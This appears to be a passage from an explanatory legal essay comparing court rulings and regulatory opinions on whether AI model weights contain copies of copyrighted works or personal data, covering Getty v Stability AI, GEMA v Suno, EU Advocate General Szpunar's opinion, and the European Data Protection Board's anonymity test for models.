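A week before the Munich judgment, the UK High Court reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty Images had sued its developer, Stability AI, for training it on Getty's photographs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports that by trial Getty had accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the training claim.

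The remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing goods rather than making them. A company is liable if it imports an "infringing copy" and knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. Getty argued that the weights were such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge held that something cannot be an infringing copy unless it contains a copy of the work. In an earlier case, a memory chip in a games console had counted as an infringing copy only while it contained the copied data. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model file, could store a copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained any of Getty's works.

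In a passage quoted by Taylor Wessing, the judge noted that the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. So the model can't contain all the images, but it could contain some. The lyrics of a song take up only a kilobyte or two. The judge accepted that models can memorise images that occur very often in their training data, such as watermarks, but there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's copyright works.

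The two cases differ in several ways:

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did OpenAI reproduce lyrics in its models? | Did Stability AI bring an "infringing copy" into the UK? |
| Claim over the training itself | Not part of the case | Dropped for lack of evidence of UK training |
| Evidence of memorisation | Recognisable lyrics in answers to simple questions | None for any of Getty's works |
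| Legal test | A fixation that can make the work perceptible | An article that has contained a copy at some time |
| Result | The models contain copies | The weights are not an infringing copy |

The evidence probably explains most of the difference between the two rulings. On Getty's evidence, the Munich court would have found no memorised work in the model. It is less clear that the British judge would have ruled for GEMA, because she might not have accepted that lyrics spread across many parameters are "stored" there, although her test would not have excluded it. Taylor Wessing also considers the two approaches comparable and attributes the different outcomes to proof.

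Tobitt (2025) reports that in December 2025 a High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", citing "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. If it wins, UK law would go further than the Munich court did, because a model could infringe without having memorised anything. Hogan Lovells lists this appeal as pending too. Mondaq reports that the judge insisted the order state that the court never ruled on the claim Getty withdrew, so the case doesn't establish that training on Getty's photographs in the UK would be legal.

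### The Suno ruling and the EU Court of Justice

On 31 July 2026, GEMA won a second case in Munich, against the American company Suno, whose model generates music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the case concerned six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them, and relatively simple prompts could make the model reproduce them. The court again treated memorisation as reproduction and refused to apply the text and data mining exception.

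The Suno ruling extends the reasoning in the OpenAI case from lyrics to music, but it isn't independent support for that reasoning because, as Meese had noted, both cases were before the same chamber. CMS reports that the court also found that Suno had obtained songs by stream-ripping, which means saving music that a service only lets people stream. Suno must stop using the works without consent, disclose information and pay damages, but it can appeal.

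GEMA says in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that the court also found that Suno's training in the United States breached US law. American courts don't have to follow a German court's reading of US law, and their own decisions differ. In 2025, two held that training language models on books was fair use, while a third rejected that defence for a legal research tool.

The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether a model contains its training data. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher objects to the use of its news articles by Google's Gemini. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons: no evidence showed that Google had trained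 Gemini on the articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discussed training but warned that some of his views on it were provisional. He considered that training involves reproducing works, but found that applying the text and data mining exception to it wouldn't conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm their owners. This is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's view of training that leads to memorisation.

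If the EU court follows his advice, it won't settle the question soon. The Munich court cited this case when it decided not to refer its own questions to the EU court, so the judges hearing OpenAI's appeal might then have to refer them.

Szpunar's main advice is that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it retrieves articles and reuses them in its answers. A publisher bringing such a claim doesn't have to prove anything about the model's parameters.

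### Should the law treat weights as a copy?

The best argument against the Munich ruling is that a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it could produce a novel that nobody has written yet. If being able to produce a text meant containing it, every model would contain every book. The parameters that help reproduce a song also help produce many other sentences, so there is no separate part to point to or delete. If one model contains copies of thousands of works, every download of that model might infringe thousands of copyrights.

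The law can distinguish between text a model could possibly produce and text it is likely to produce. A model that has memorised a passage may have a one in three chance of completing it, while its chance of producing a similar unfamiliar passage may be less than one in a billion billion. The prompt can't account for that difference. If a model is given only a song's title, which is a few words long, and returns 70 correct words of the song without searching the web, most of the information must have come from its parameters.

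That reply works for lyrics that come out when someone asks for them, but it doesn't say how likely a passage has to be before it counts. Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts, which haven't decided the question, will find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call that result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases.)

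Such a test would need evidence about each work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an expert who used prompts designed to extract text couldn't get any of Meta's Llama models to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. Cooper and colleagues found almost no memorisation of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but one of the same models had memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. A court could reasonably decide that the model contains Rowling's book but not Kadrey's.

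The test would also make whether a model contains a copy depend on how people access the model. A company that blocks nearly all extraction from its chatbot could argue that the model contains no copy, while a company that publishes the same weights for download could not. This fits the practical harm to authors, but it is odd for the same file to count as a copy on one computer and not on another.

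### When does a model contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, however it is worded. A model that reveals a patient's diagnosis can therefore raise a data protection question even if it doesn't repeat the patient's letter word for word.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that a model's parameters represent relationships between tokens, which are often only fragments of words, and that neither the tokens nor the relationships identify anyone. It accepted that the GDPR applies to training on personal data and to the prompts and answers of a system that uses the model.

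Whether a model holds personal data should depend on whether someone can extract that data from it, as Nasr and colleagues did with personal details from GPT-3.5-turbo. The argument that a model holds no personal data because individual tokens don't identify anyone is weak, since the individual letters in a medical file don't identify anyone either.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be assessed case by case. It considers such a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

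Under this test, regulators must assess each model separately. They can consider how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including membership inference.

The board's test depends on likelihood, so it resembles Lemley and Cooper's prediction more than the Munich court's remark about special knowledge. A passage that would take billions of years to extract might count as a copy under the court's remark, even though the model containing it might count as anonymous under the board's test.

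### Access, erasure and models trained by others

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' letters, or downloads one that another company trained on personal data. The two views have different consequences:

| Question | Hamburg's view | The board's view, if the model isn't anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR apply to storing the model? | No | Yes |
| What can a patient ask to see? | Data in the training set, prompts and answers | Also data in the model |
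| What can a patient ask to have erased? | The same data, but nothing in the parameters | Potentially data in the parameters too |
| Does unlawful training affect later use? | No | It may |

Access requests are difficult under the board's approach, because nobody can search a model's parameters for a name. The hospital could question the model about the patient, but that wouldn't find everything it had memorised, and some answers could be made up. To meet an erasure request, the hospital could filter the patient's details out of the model's answers. Whether that is enough should depend on who can reach the model, since anyone with the model file can bypass the filter. If it isn't enough, the hospital may have to retrain the model.

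Regulators can also act without a patient's request. The board noted that they can impose fines, restrict the use of a model or, in serious cases, order a developer to delete it.

A business that deploys someone else's model, such as a hospital, has more to do under the board's approach than under Hamburg's. Hamburg would hold the hospital responsible for what it enters and what comes out, but not for how the developer trained the model. The board expects the hospital to check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, for example by asking where it came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks. If the model really is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. The GDPR still applies to any patient data the hospital enters.

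### Decisions and proposals since 2025

In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority let Meta train on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users after the company changed its plans. Two days later, the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop the training. Neither decision resolved the disagreement, because both dealt mainly with whether Meta could use the posts rather than with what the finished model would contain.

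In July 2025, the French authority, CNIL, published guidance on applying the board's test. It advises developers to test whether people can extract personal data from a model and to document the results, so that they can show whether the GDPR applies to the model.

A September 2025 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, complicates such tests. The court held that data with the names removed can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, but not necessarily for a recipient that can't. By the same reasoning, a model's weights could be personal data for a developer that still has the training records and anonymous for a company that rents the model.

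The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition.

The same proposal included a rule for sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a model by accident. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The rule assumes that a model can contain personal data, contrary to Hamburg's view. Developers could follow it much more easily for a hosted model than for one anyone can download, because they can't filter the answers of copies running on other people's computers.
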